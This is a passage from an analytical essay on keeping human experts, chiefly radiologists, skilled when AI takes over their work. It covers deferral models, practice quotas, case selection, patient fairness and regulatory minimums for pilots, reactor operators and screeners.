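With Δ at 2, for instance, someone who does half the cases ends up with a skill of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33. Rearranging the formula gives the share of cases that people must keep to hold a chosen level of skill:

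share kept = (Δ × skill) / (1 − skill + Δ × skill)

| Δ | Share kept to hold skill at 0.8 | Share kept to hold skill at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 95% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% |

If Δ is 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in most of their illustrations, the AI could take only one case in nine without skill falling below 0.8, so there would be little point in having it. If Δ is 0.01, people would need to keep only about one case in 25. Neither figure is a recommendation, because Huang and Vishnoi built the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible and acknowledge that it is not calibrated.

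The retention studies suggest that Δ may be below 1 for simple skills, which people often learn in days or weeks and lose over months. Radiologists train for years. If their skill faded as fast as a simple one, Δ could be well above 1, but their skill may also take years to fade.

An organisation could estimate Δ from its own records. Huang and Vishnoi suggest logging who did each task, regularly testing people on randomly chosen tasks without the AI, and fitting the model to the changes in their scores. Suppose a team has kept 20% of its cases for a long time and its skill has settled at 0.7. The formula then gives a Δ of about 0.11, and the team would have to keep about 30% of the cases to hold its skill at 0.8. If skill is still falling when the team is tested, as it may be three months after the AI arrived, the estimate of Δ will be too low.

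In the basic model, people learn nothing from cases they hand over. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who study the AI's answers. If this learning is as strong as the decay, someone who hands over every case still keeps half the AI's skill. Skimming an answer before approving it would presumably teach much less.

### When reliance follows performance

These calculations hold the share of work fixed. In practice, people rely more on an AI when it does better than they do, so Huang and Vishnoi let reliance rise while the AI outperforms the person and fall while it does worse. In their model, the person ends up either fully skilled and doing all the work or at the lowest skill level and handing everything over, depending on their starting skill and reliance.

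If a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.8 and Δ is 2, the person has to do 89% of the cases to stay at 0.8. If they do only 85%, their skill falls slightly below the AI's, and the AI looks like the better choice. They then hand over a few more cases, get less practice and lose more skill. If they start at 93% instead, their skill rises above the AI's and they take work back. When Δ is 0.1, this tipping point is at 29% of the cases.

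Beginners tip into decline at lower levels of reliance than experienced people do. A better AI lowers the tipping point for everyone.

The decline can be hard to see from the results. When someone starts out less skilled than the AI, its help may improve their combined performance at first, but later they do worse than if they had never used it. A better AI can greatly delay this, so a manager who looks only at output may see good results for several years.

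That reversal depends on the model's strong assumption that people who practise on every case eventually become perfect and so overtake any AI. In the invented hospital from earlier, the doctors reached 94% and the AI 95%, so using the AI would not have made results worse while it worked. The doctors' lost skill would have hurt results only when the AI failed.

The tipping point also disappears if the organisation fixes the share of work that people do, because skill then settles at the same level wherever it started. A minimum share would have a similar effect, because skill could not stay below the level that the minimum supports. With Δ at 0.1 and a minimum of 29%, that level is 0.8. A deferral rule that an organisation keeps retraining on people's latest accuracy has neither a fixed nor a minimum share unless someone adds one.

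Another remedy is to penalize use of the AI. Huang and Vishnoi measure loss as the square of the distance from perfect performance, so an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. A penalty of 0.05 raises this to 0.09, the loss of an AI with a skill of 0.7. Reliance then grows as if the AI's skill were 0.7, and more people stay on the side of the tipping point where their skill recovers. Many learning-to-defer methods do the opposite and penalize asking the person.

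### Why a more reliable AI may demand more practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai, in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model workers who are less skilled than the AI. The AI fails with probability π, and a worker then does the task alone. The employer chooses h, the share of the workflow that goes through the worker. This share can include reviewing the AI's output as well as doing the work by hand. Two terms determine how the worker's skill changes in each period:

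- Loss is γ × (1 − h) × (1 − π) × gap. The worker loses skill when the employer leaves the work to the AI and the AI functions.
- Gain is φ × h × π × (1 − π) × gap. The worker learns from an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails.

The gap is the difference between the AI's skill and the worker's, and γ and φ set the speeds of loss and learning. Skill holds steady when the two terms are equal. The gap and the factor (1 − π) cancel, which leaves the minimum share:

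h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails 30% of the time, a quarter of the work has to go through the worker. If it fails 10% of the time, the share rises to half, and at 1% it reaches 91%. As failures become rarer, the worker learns less from each hour of involvement and so needs more hours to offset the same loss of skill.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to actual occupations. Radiologists would need to stay engaged in 92% of the work with an AI that fails 10% of the time, and software developers in 75% with an AI that fails 30% of the time. If those figures were right, routing work to humans for practice would cancel most of the work the AI saves.

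They depend on the idea that failures are "the only learning events", as Bauer puts it. This is plausible for someone who watches an AI and steps in when it goes wrong, since there is little to do while it is right. It is much less plausible for someone working through a practice case. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then learns the correct answer has practised whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. If the link between recent flying and skill in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study was causal, the pilots benefited from recent flying in general, and very little of that flying can have involved a failure.

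The assumption does fit one part of an overseer's job, which is diagnosing errors. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and were better at diagnosing them. People may need to encounter failures to learn to diagnose them, even if they can learn the task itself from ordinary cases.

*Managing the Human Fallback* also gives a version of the formula that accepts other assumptions about learning. If ℓ stands for how much a worker learns at a given failure rate, then

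h = γ(1 − π) / (φℓ + γ(1 − π))

Setting ℓ to 1 means that the worker learns equally from every case. Keeping φ at ten times γ gives these minimum shares:

| AI's failure rate | If learning depends on failures | If every case teaches equally |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 91% | 9.0% |

The constant φ means something slightly different in each column, so the trends matter more than the levels. In the first column, a more reliable AI makes it almost impossible to maintain skill without giving up automation. In the second, the minimum share rises only slightly and never exceeds one case in eleven. If workers learn only while the AI functions, for example by studying its good output, reliability makes no difference. An organisation using the formula therefore has to find out how its people learn, and the retention studies don't settle that.

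The model has other limits. Its workers lose skill faster the further they are below the AI's level. With the AI at 0.9, a failure rate of 10% and γ at 0.3, an idle worker at 0.5 would lose about 0.11 in one period, while one at 0.85 would lose about 0.01. Workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without any practice. Huang and Vishnoi assume nearly the reverse, that the most skilled have the most to lose. The evidence that novices who don't practise after training lose skill faster than people with some experience slightly favours *Managing the Human Fallback*. But its model can't show how much practice an expert who is better than the AI needs, and such an expert may be the most useful overseer. The model's parameter values, like Huang and Vishnoi's, are illustrative.

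The practice an employer chooses to provide may differ from what maintains skill. In the version with a single employer, the firm brings its weaker workers only up to a target level. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm expects to need those workers less often, so it lowers the target, even though the share needed to hold skill steady rises. Competition for staff can change this, because workers may prefer a job that builds their skill. But a firm can also let a competitor do the training and then hire the trained workers.

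### From a share of cases to a number

Both models measure practice by the share of cases a person handles, not the number. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula, someone who does five cases out of ten keeps as much skill as someone who does 5,000 out of 10,000. But people need a certain number of cases within a certain time to stay skilled. The legal minimums, for example, count landings for airline pilots and shifts for reactor operators.

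A number converts easily into a share:

share = (people to keep in practice × cases each needs) / total cases

Suppose the doctors in the invented hospital each need 200 unaided cases a year to keep their skills. This figure is made up, because nobody has measured the real one. The hospital's ten doctors would need 2,000 of its 10,000 cases, or 20%. A national service with 100,000 cases and the same ten doctors would need only 2%. A small clinic with 1,000 cases and two doctors would need 40%, so its doctors might do better to practise on cases from elsewhere.

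The hospital can also reduce the share by keeping fewer doctors in practice, but it needs enough of them to take over if the AI fails. If one doctor can handle 2,500 cases a year, the hospital needs four to cover all 10,000. Keeping four in practice takes 800 cases, or 8%. Adding two more to allow for illness and resignations brings the share to 12%. The other four doctors would gradually lose the skill, so the hospital could no longer count on them to check the AI's work on these cases either.

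In the Córdoba trial, sending one in twenty of the cleared exams back to radiologists would create about 2,000 readings. The same rate would give each radiologist 200 readings if ten shared the work, or 500 if four did.

The hospital should record the longest gap between unaided cases as well as the yearly total, because a doctor can do enough cases in a year and still be out of practice for most of it. Two hundred cases a year is about four a week if spread evenly. A doctor who did them all in January would go eleven months without one and, on Tatel's estimates for accuracy, would be more than a standard deviation worse by December.

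The trial proposed earlier, in which doctors would do none, 5% or 20% of their exams without AI, could supply the missing number if it also recorded how many exams each doctor did. Until then, an organisation can start with more practice than it expects to need and reduce it in small steps, as long as unaided test scores hold up. It should wait several months before each reduction so that any loss has time to appear.

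## Choosing which cases to send to people for practice

Suppose the invented hospital decides that each of its ten doctors needs 200 practice cases a year. The AI is more accurate than the doctors on every kind of case, so the standard deferral rule, which gives each case to whoever is more likely to get it right, would send the doctors none. The hospital can change the rule either by counting the value of practice in the doctors' favor or by reserving 2,000 cases a year for them and letting the rule choose which ones.

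### Adding a practice value to the rule

The first change adds one term, v, to the person's side of the comparison:

send case x to the person if P(person is right | x) + v ≥ P(AI is right | x)

The practice value v is how much accuracy is worth giving up today for the future benefit of having the person do the case. If v is two percentage points, the person gets every case on which the AI is at most two points more accurate than they are.

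Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives a more general version of this comparison. One way of organising work is better than another if

Δ + γL > cost of switching

Here Δ is the difference in results now, and L is the difference in the value of what each arrangement leaves behind, such as people's skill. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives the future less weight than the present. When a person does a case that the AI would do better, Δ is negative, so L has to be large enough to make up for it. The practice value v is therefore γL minus any loss from switching.

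Few organisations could calculate L, because it depends on how much one case adds to a person's skill, how often the AI will fail and how much harm a less skilled person would do when the AI fails.

### Reserving a quota

A hospital that knows roughly how many cases its doctors need can avoid that calculation by setting a quota. It sorts cases by the size of the AI's lead and gives doctors those with the smallest lead until the quota is full. Suppose its 10,000 cases fall into four classes:

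| Cases a year | AI's lead over the doctors | Errors added if doctors take them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 10 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 40 |
| 3,000 | 1.6 points | 48 |

To fill a quota of 2,000 cases, the doctors take the whole first class and half of the second. This adds 2 + 5 = 7 errors a year, compared with 20 if the hospital chose the cases at random.

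On the last cases admitted under the quota, the AI's lead over doctors is 0.5 percentage points, so every 200 extra practice cases at this point add one error. A practice value of 0.5 points also separates the classes doctors work on from the classes they don't.

Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, proves a general result of this kind. One example is an employment agency that has a limited budget for job training and has to reach a minimum share of the unemployed. The best policy trains someone if

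gain − λ × cost + ν ≥ 0

where λ is the price of the budget limit and ν is the price of the minimum share. For practice cases, the gain is the person's accuracy minus the AI's, the cost is the person's time, and ν is the practice value. If people already get enough cases through ordinary deferral, ν is zero and the rule needs no change.

Cerulli also tested a shortcut that ranks candidates by gain divided by cost, and found that it can choose badly when costs vary and the minimum is hard to meet. For example, suppose sending either of two practice cases to a person lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, but one case takes five minutes and the other twenty. The shortcut prefers the twenty-minute case because it loses less accuracy per minute, but that case is the worse choice unless longer cases teach more.

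Adjusting v alone can't always fill a quota exactly. The hospital's rule admits all 3,000 cases in the first two classes when v is 0.5 points, but only 1,000 when v is 0.4. To get 2,000, the hospital needs a lottery among the tied cases. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a person always knows the answer but can take only a limited share of cases. Every case is equally worth deferring, so a rule based on a cutoff alone defers none of them. Picking the permitted share at random stays within the limit and makes fewer errors.

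A fixed practice value and a quota give very different results when accuracy changes. Suppose a new version of the AI is three points more accurate on every class. If v stays at 0.5 points, the doctors get no practice cases. With the quota they still get 2,000, but these now add 67 errors a year instead of 7, and v would have to rise to 3.5 points to send them that many. The same would happen if the doctors became three points less accurate. The rule that Mou and colleagues propose tracks a person's accuracy over time and gives less work to someone who is declining. A fixed practice value prevents that only until the decline exceeds v.

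A quota is therefore safer for keeping people in practice, but the hospital has to track how much performance it loses by sending cases to doctors instead of the AI. If that loss grows, the AI is improving or the doctors are losing skill, and testing each alone would show which.

The quota should also apply to each person over a short period. Otherwise, a few doctors could use up the year's practice cases by spring. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets limits for each expert in each batch of cases, such as a day's work, because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. Those limits are maximums, but a practice floor needs minimums in the same form, such as 17 unaided cases per doctor per month.

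### Four ways to choose the cases

Giving doctors the near-ties, the cases where the AI's lead is smallest, loses the least accuracy, but doctors learn very little from some of them. The lead may be tiny because the doctor and the AI both get 99% of such cases right, or because both get 60% right, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

In the model by Yang and colleagues, a low-skilled worker who does a training task unaided loses 5 points and has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. Doing a repetitive task unaided loses the same 5 points, but the chance is only 5%. A novel task, which the AI can't do well either, loses 1 point and brings a 20% chance. With these illustrative numbers, the chance of becoming highly skilled is highest per point lost on hard tasks that both the worker and the AI do badly. A hospital would need to be careful about choosing cases this way, because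 a patient whose case neither the AI nor the doctor can handle needs a more skilled doctor.

Choosing near-ties also relies on accurate estimates. The cases where the AI's estimated lead is smallest will tend to be those where the hospital has overestimated its doctors or underestimated the AI. Sending those cases to doctors will then cause more than the seven errors the hospital expected, and with 2,000 cases a year, the hospital could take several years to notice.

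Random selection gives people the same mix of cases they would face if they had to take over. It also gives a fair measure of their skill. But it provides little practice on rare cases. If a disease accounts for one case in 500, a doctor who gets 200 random cases a year has only about a one in three chance of seeing it in that year.

To fill this gap, the hospital can reserve some places for rare types. It could record when each doctor last handled each type and raise v as the interval grows. This works only for types that the AI recognises. If the AI mistakes a rare disease for a common one, the case will reach a doctor for practice only by chance, so there is good reason to keep selecting some cases at random.

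A doctor can also see too high a proportion of rare types and start to suspect them everywhere. Long runs of cases with the same answer are a problem too, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that deferral can send people such runs. It cites research on multiple-choice exams in which students who noticed that the correct answer kept appearing in the same position began to doubt themselves, changed their answers and became less accurate. Radiologists given a batch of exams the Córdoba AI had cleared might likewise start to see cancers that weren't there. Mixing those exams into their other work would make this less likely.

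Cases at the edge of a person's ability probably teach the most, especially to beginners, but sending them to people leads to more errors. If a doctor gets 70% of a class of cases right and the AI gets 90%, giving the doctor 200 of them adds about 40 errors. To identify such cases, the hospital also needs an up-to-date estimate of each doctor's ability on each class, which takes a lot of recent answers. They are better suited to supervised work, or to parallel work where the doctor's answer doesn't decide the outcome.

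No experiment seems to compare these methods for keeping experts skilled. A reasonable starting point would be to choose half of each doctor's practice cases at random and the rest from types the doctor hasn't handled recently. Across ten doctors, the random half would come to 1,000 cases a year, enough to show a moderate decline in the group's accuracy.

### A simulation of where to send human review

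Heydari simulated the related decision of where an organisation should use limited human review. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and each case has three stages. An AI does every stage, and a case succeeds only if all three results are right. Each stage has its own specialist, but the organisation can do only one review per period.

At the start, each AI is wrong 40% of the time, and a specialist who reviews an error corrects it 40% of the time. Each review has a 25% chance of raising the specialist's correction rate, first to 65% and then to 90%. Each correction has an 80% chance of lowering the AI's error rate, first to 25% and then to 10%.

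| How the organisation assigns reviews | Successful cases, after the cost of review |
|---|---|
| Random stage each time | 26.30 |
| Fixed rotation | 26.60 |
| Best schedule planned in advance | 26.62 |
| Best policy that responds to what people and AIs have learned | 29.15 |
| Simple priority rule | 29.15 |

Later cases count slightly less in the totals. The simple rule sends each review to the stage with the least accurate AI and breaks ties in favour of the most capable specialist. Reviews stop once every AI has reached its best level.

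The advantage of responding to progress came from the AIs' learning. When both the specialists and the AIs could learn, the best responsive policy beat the best advance schedule by 2.53 cases. The advantage was 1.04 cases when only the AIs could learn, and less than 0.001 when only the specialists could. For human practice alone, an advance schedule did just as well, which is encouraging for a hospital that wants a simple scheme.

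However, the simulated specialists never forget anything and the AIs never suddenly get worse, so the rule can favour the most capable specialist and stop all reviews when the AIs are good enough. In a real hospital, the weaker specialists would get less practice, and eventually nobody would get any. A rule for practice routing would have to keep sending cases to people after that point. Heydari's model also covers only reviews of the AI's work, not whole tasks that people do themselves.

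### Making the practice count

In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, Temple University psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second." For a practice case, this means committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. Showing the AI's reasoning alongside its answer is a poor substitute. Heydari cites one study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In another study Heydari cites, interfaces that forced people to think first reduced overreliance but took more effort.

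Knowing that a case was chosen for practice can reveal the AI's answer. If Córdoba's radiologists knew that an exam was a practice case, they would also know that the AI had cleared it. Staff should know that the scheme exists, but practice exams should arrive unmarked among the others.

People also need to find out fairly soon whether they were right. The quickest feedback is the AI's answer, shown after the person has committed to their own. But the AI is sometimes wrong, and someone who assumes it is always right will learn its mistakes. A colleague could settle disagreements, and the hospital could pass on biopsy results when they arrive. If two cases are otherwise equally suitable, the one whose true answer will be known sooner is better for practice.

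The third requirement is enough time to do the practice cases properly. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Someone already at a sensible daily limit can take practice cases only if other work is removed. If doctors spend much less time on practice cases than on similar cases elsewhere, they are probably rushing.

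### Parallel cases

Parallel cases, which the AI and a doctor answer separately, can give doctors practice as well as measure their skill. If the hospital always acts on the AI's answer, 2,000 parallel cases add no errors, but they take doctors as much time as 2,000 live cases.

The hospital can also use the doctor's answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 94%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 208 of the 2,000 cases, and the AI would be wrong on 94 of those. If another doctor with the same accuracy settled each disagreement, about 18 errors would remain, compared with 100 for the AI alone. This would add about 10% to the human work of reading the 2,000 cases. The real gain would be smaller because difficult cases tend to mislead both the doctor and the AI.

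Parallel cases have two weaknesses as practice. First, people may try less hard when they know their answer won't count. Referring disagreements to a colleague helps, since the first doctor's answer can then change what happens to the patient. Second, much physical work allows only one attempt. Two readers can interpret the same X-ray, but a surgeon and a robot can't both perform the same operation on one patient. In a colonoscopy, software could check the recording afterwards, but if it found a missed polyp, the doctor would have to insert the camera again.

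### Handing a task back for ten minutes

The closest thing to a direct test of practice routing is a flight simulator experiment. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people watch an automated engine display for three 30-minute sessions while they did two other tasks, tracking and fuel management, by hand. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring fell below a set standard did so. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

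All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again.

This is good evidence that a spell of manual work can improve monitoring for a while. The spell may have restored people's attention or reminded them what a failure looks like. It is much weaker evidence about long-term skill, because the experiment lasted only an hour and a half. That is too short for anyone to lose an established skill, as a radiologist might after five years without reading ordinary scans.

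Even the short-term benefit may depend on how long each spell of manual control lasts. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), 54 students had repeated five-minute manual spells, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions during the manual spells, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation was back on. Five minutes may have been too short. Each condition also had only nine people.

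Later research has not settled the question about long-term skill. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which a system or its user shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Adaptive automation modestly improved the handling of failures and other safety measures compared with fixed arrangements, by about 0.3 standard deviations. None of the studies measured long-term skill retention. Two tested people's manual performance afterwards; one found no difference and the other suggested a slight decline. Hilburn, who studied adaptive automation and mental workload, noted that the early evidence for a benefit to manual skills came mostly from control and monitoring tasks, which are fairly different from diagnosis.

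In Johnson's review, switches triggered by a person's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and people can experience them as a reprimand. Parasuraman and colleagues found that both of their triggers worked, but a doctor who gets extra cases only after a poor result may well see them as a punishment. Assigning practice cases to everyone by rota avoids this, and the hospital can still privately give someone more practice.

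*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) argues that repeatedly taking over and giving up control is a problem as a long-term strategy because of the overhead of switching. That overhead is close to zero for a radiologist opening one more scan. But an operator taking over a running process has to catch up with it first, so a few long spells of manual control would waste less time than many short ones.

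### What hospitals are doing

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to add safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Managers at Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinise every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

Sessions without AI are easiest to find in teaching. AAMC describes a professor at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. The University of Missouri's medical school has reworked its curriculum to combine AI with critical thinking. For example, students work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate. These exercises help people who are still learning. Experienced doctors would need something similar in their working week, though the Polish colonoscopy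 result suggests that AI-free days alone may not be enough.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in the same article that AI tools should periodically test or coach their users. A reading program could do this by withholding its answer on a few cases a week until the doctor has responded. These would effectively be practice cases and would require little new administration.

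Another option is to have people read every exam but assign fewer readers to some of them. Heydari describes the MASAI mammography trial, in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each exam. The workload fell by 44.3%, with a similar rate of cancer detection. Córdoba's approach saved more work, but MASAI kept radiologists familiar with healthy tissue because a radiologist still read every exam, including the ordinary ones. The AI also supported these readings, so they were not fully unaided practice. Heydari notes that the long-term effect on radiologists' skill is a separate question.

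Some doctors think certain skills can be allowed to lapse. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Wachter makes a similar point about no longer being able to read a map.

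They are right that an organisation shouldn't have people practise a skill nobody will need. But Chehade's worry faded because surgeons gained another way to handle the complications. For each type of case, a hospital should ask what would happen if the AI were unavailable for a month. If a second system could take over, or the work could wait, the doctors may not need the practice. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the same event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", which suggests that many hospitals don't yet have an alternative.

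### Is it fair to the person whose case is used?

A practice case may give one patient a less accurate decision so that others will have a competent doctor later. With random selection, the invented hospital would make one extra error for every 100 practice patients, compared with one for about every 290 if it selected near-ties. Those patients could reasonably complain that the hospital had a more accurate answer available and chose not to use it.

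One reply is that the patients whose cases are used for practice also share the benefit. A woman who is screened every two years might have a practice reading in one round and rely on a skilled radiologist during an AI failure in another. This reply is strongest when cases are selected at random, because every patient then has the same chance of being chosen. Selecting cases where the AI is only slightly better than doctors may concentrate the burden. If the AI is less accurate for some group of patients, its lead over doctors may be smaller there, and that group's cases would then go to people more often.

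The hospital can limit the risk by giving doctors only cases where an error would do little harm or where someone would catch it in time. But then doctors get no practice on the serious cases where a backup matters most. Skill at reading minor fractures may not transfer to reading head injuries.

Supervision allows practice on more serious cases, because a senior doctor can check the answer before anyone acts on it. This takes a second person's time. The senior doctor also has to stay in practice, so a department can't rely on supervision alone to keep its skills. If the AI does the checking instead, the practice case becomes a parallel case.

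Parallel cases come closest to removing the objection. When a colleague settles disagreements, the patients chosen for practice may get better decisions than other patients, and those who weren't chosen would then be the ones to complain. Parallel cases still take up doctors' time that the hospital could have spent on other patients, and they don't work for physical tasks that can't be done twice.

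Teaching hospitals already do something like practice routing. They let trainees treat patients whom a consultant would probably treat better, because otherwise there would eventually be no consultants. This comparison supports giving practice cases to juniors if they are supervised as medical trainees are. It is weaker for established experts, who already have the skill and may need only a modest amount of work to keep it. Patients can also often ask for someone other than a trainee. If a hospital told patients about practice cases and let them decline, well-informed patients would probably decline more often, and more of the burden would fall on the others.

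The comparison also holds only if there is no harmless way to learn. A trainee surgeon eventually has to operate on a living patient, but a radiologist can practice on last year's scans, with no patient waiting for the result. A hospital that uses live cases for practice therefore has to show that radiologists learn something from them that they can't learn from old scans.

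## Using simulators and planted errors in place of live cases

Radiologists can practise on last year's scans, because a stored scan doesn't change. It is harder for reactor operators and pilots to repeat past work, and rehearsing accidents on real equipment would be dangerous, so their industries built simulators. Their regulators also had to decide how much real work operators and pilots still need.

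### Reactor operators

Under the federal rules on reactor staff (eCFR, *Conditions of licenses*), a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay on active status. That is 56 to 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction, in the job they are going back to, before they return. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers.

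Hours on shift don't guarantee practice, since an operator could spend all 60 hours watching a plant run steadily. The requalification rules in the eCFR therefore list 27 control tasks and plant events, which operators cover as far as they apply to their plant. Operators repeat 12 of these every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They repeat the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. A plant can also replace the list with its own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

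Every operator takes an operating test each year, and those who do badly go into accelerated retraining. A plant that has a simulator must also test the simulator's performance throughout its life and correct any differences from the real control room. NRC inspectors check the simulator, how well the plant assesses its staff, and whether individual operators meet the conditions of their licences.

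The regulator came to trust simulators gradually. According to the Federal Register (2001), a 1987 rule required licence applicants to make five significant changes to reactivity or power on the actual plant. By 1999, NRC staff had enough experience with plant-specific simulators to think that a faithful one might be an acceptable alternative. The current rules allow this, but still require a minimum number of shifts.

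### Airline pilots

The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* rule requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, all of which can be done in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, and at least one of those take-offs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Captains also take a proficiency check every year, with a further check or simulator training in between.

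Three landings show little about whether a pilot could fly the rest of the route by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to address this through advice. After an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors, FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested occasionally flying whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. It also listed manoeuvres the agency had added to required training, such as recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading.

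The current version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), keeps this advice and warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that test results may not reflect their underlying skill. One alternative it suggests is a visual approach from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust, the usual guidance display or help from air traffic control.

This advice isn't binding, and neither is the European regulator's equivalent, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). Both of the later FAA documents also tell airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. A reasonable argument for this is that the captain is supposed to weigh the weather, the traffic and the crew's fatigue before switching off the autopilot, and a pilot who is two hours short of a quota at the end of the month might choose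 a bad moment.

But advice without a number is hard to check. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis backed this up. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines:

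- Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.
- Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such places.
- None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed set an amount of time for manual flying.

Simulator checks didn't fill the gap, because the rules let pilots use automation during many of the exercises. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most people "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes while being graded.

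Asking pilots about their hand flying is a poor substitute for testing it. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 when flying manoeuvres on basic instruments, where the FAA's standard was 4.

In 2020 the FAA announced a survey of how airlines had taken up its 2017 advice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a later international survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Some respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because any deviation will show up in the flight-data monitoring. Others said the least experienced pilots practise least. The sample is small, but hospitals could plausibly have the same problem. Doctors will find reasons to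 avoid practice cases if a poor result leads straight to a call from a manager.

The reactor rules are the better model for setting a minimum amount of practice, because an inspector can check an operator's record against the requirement. The FAA's objection to arbitrary quotas still applies, since neither set of rules comes with evidence that its number is the right one.

### A minimum number of mammograms

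Federal quality standards already require radiologists who read mammograms in the United States to have read at least 960 live exams in the past 24 months, an average of 40 a month. Those who fall short must read, under direct supervision, either 240 exams or enough to bring their total back up to 960, whichever is fewer.

Britain's breast screening programme expects its readers to handle 5,000 cases a year, about ten times the United States minimum. The two figures can't both mark the point at which skill starts to fade. They probably partly reflect how each service is organised, with large screening centres in Britain and many smaller practices in the United States.

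Screening AI could make the American minimum matter much more. A radiologist who reads 1,200 exams a year is well above the required 480. If an AI cleared the same share of exams as in Córdoba, about 436 would be left, too few to qualify. The clinic would have to concentrate the work on fewer people or send some cleared exams back to radiologists. The second option would be practice routing, prompted by a rule that predates it. But the rule also counts exams read with AI support, so meeting it doesn't show that a radiologist can read well without AI.

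### Airport screeners

Airport screeners almost never find a real threat, so many X-ray machines have software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious. If the screener lets the bag through, it shows what they missed. The machine records the result either way.

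Planted errors are useful beyond testing because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people had mostly raised their threshold for saying "yes", and hadn't become much worse at telling the pictures apart. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback lowered the threshold again for a while.

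Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases as a separate set, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

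Planted errors keep people expecting to find something, which addresses a different problem from skill decay. They may also teach a screener what an unfamiliar weapon looks like, if the feedback is good. But a radiologist who has forgotten how to judge a shadow on a scan won't relearn it from an occasional planted cancer.

Running such a system well takes some administration. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration was not making sure its threat image data were complete. As with manual flying, the agency in charge had only a partial record of the practice people were supposed to be getting.

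### Whether simulator skill carries over to real work

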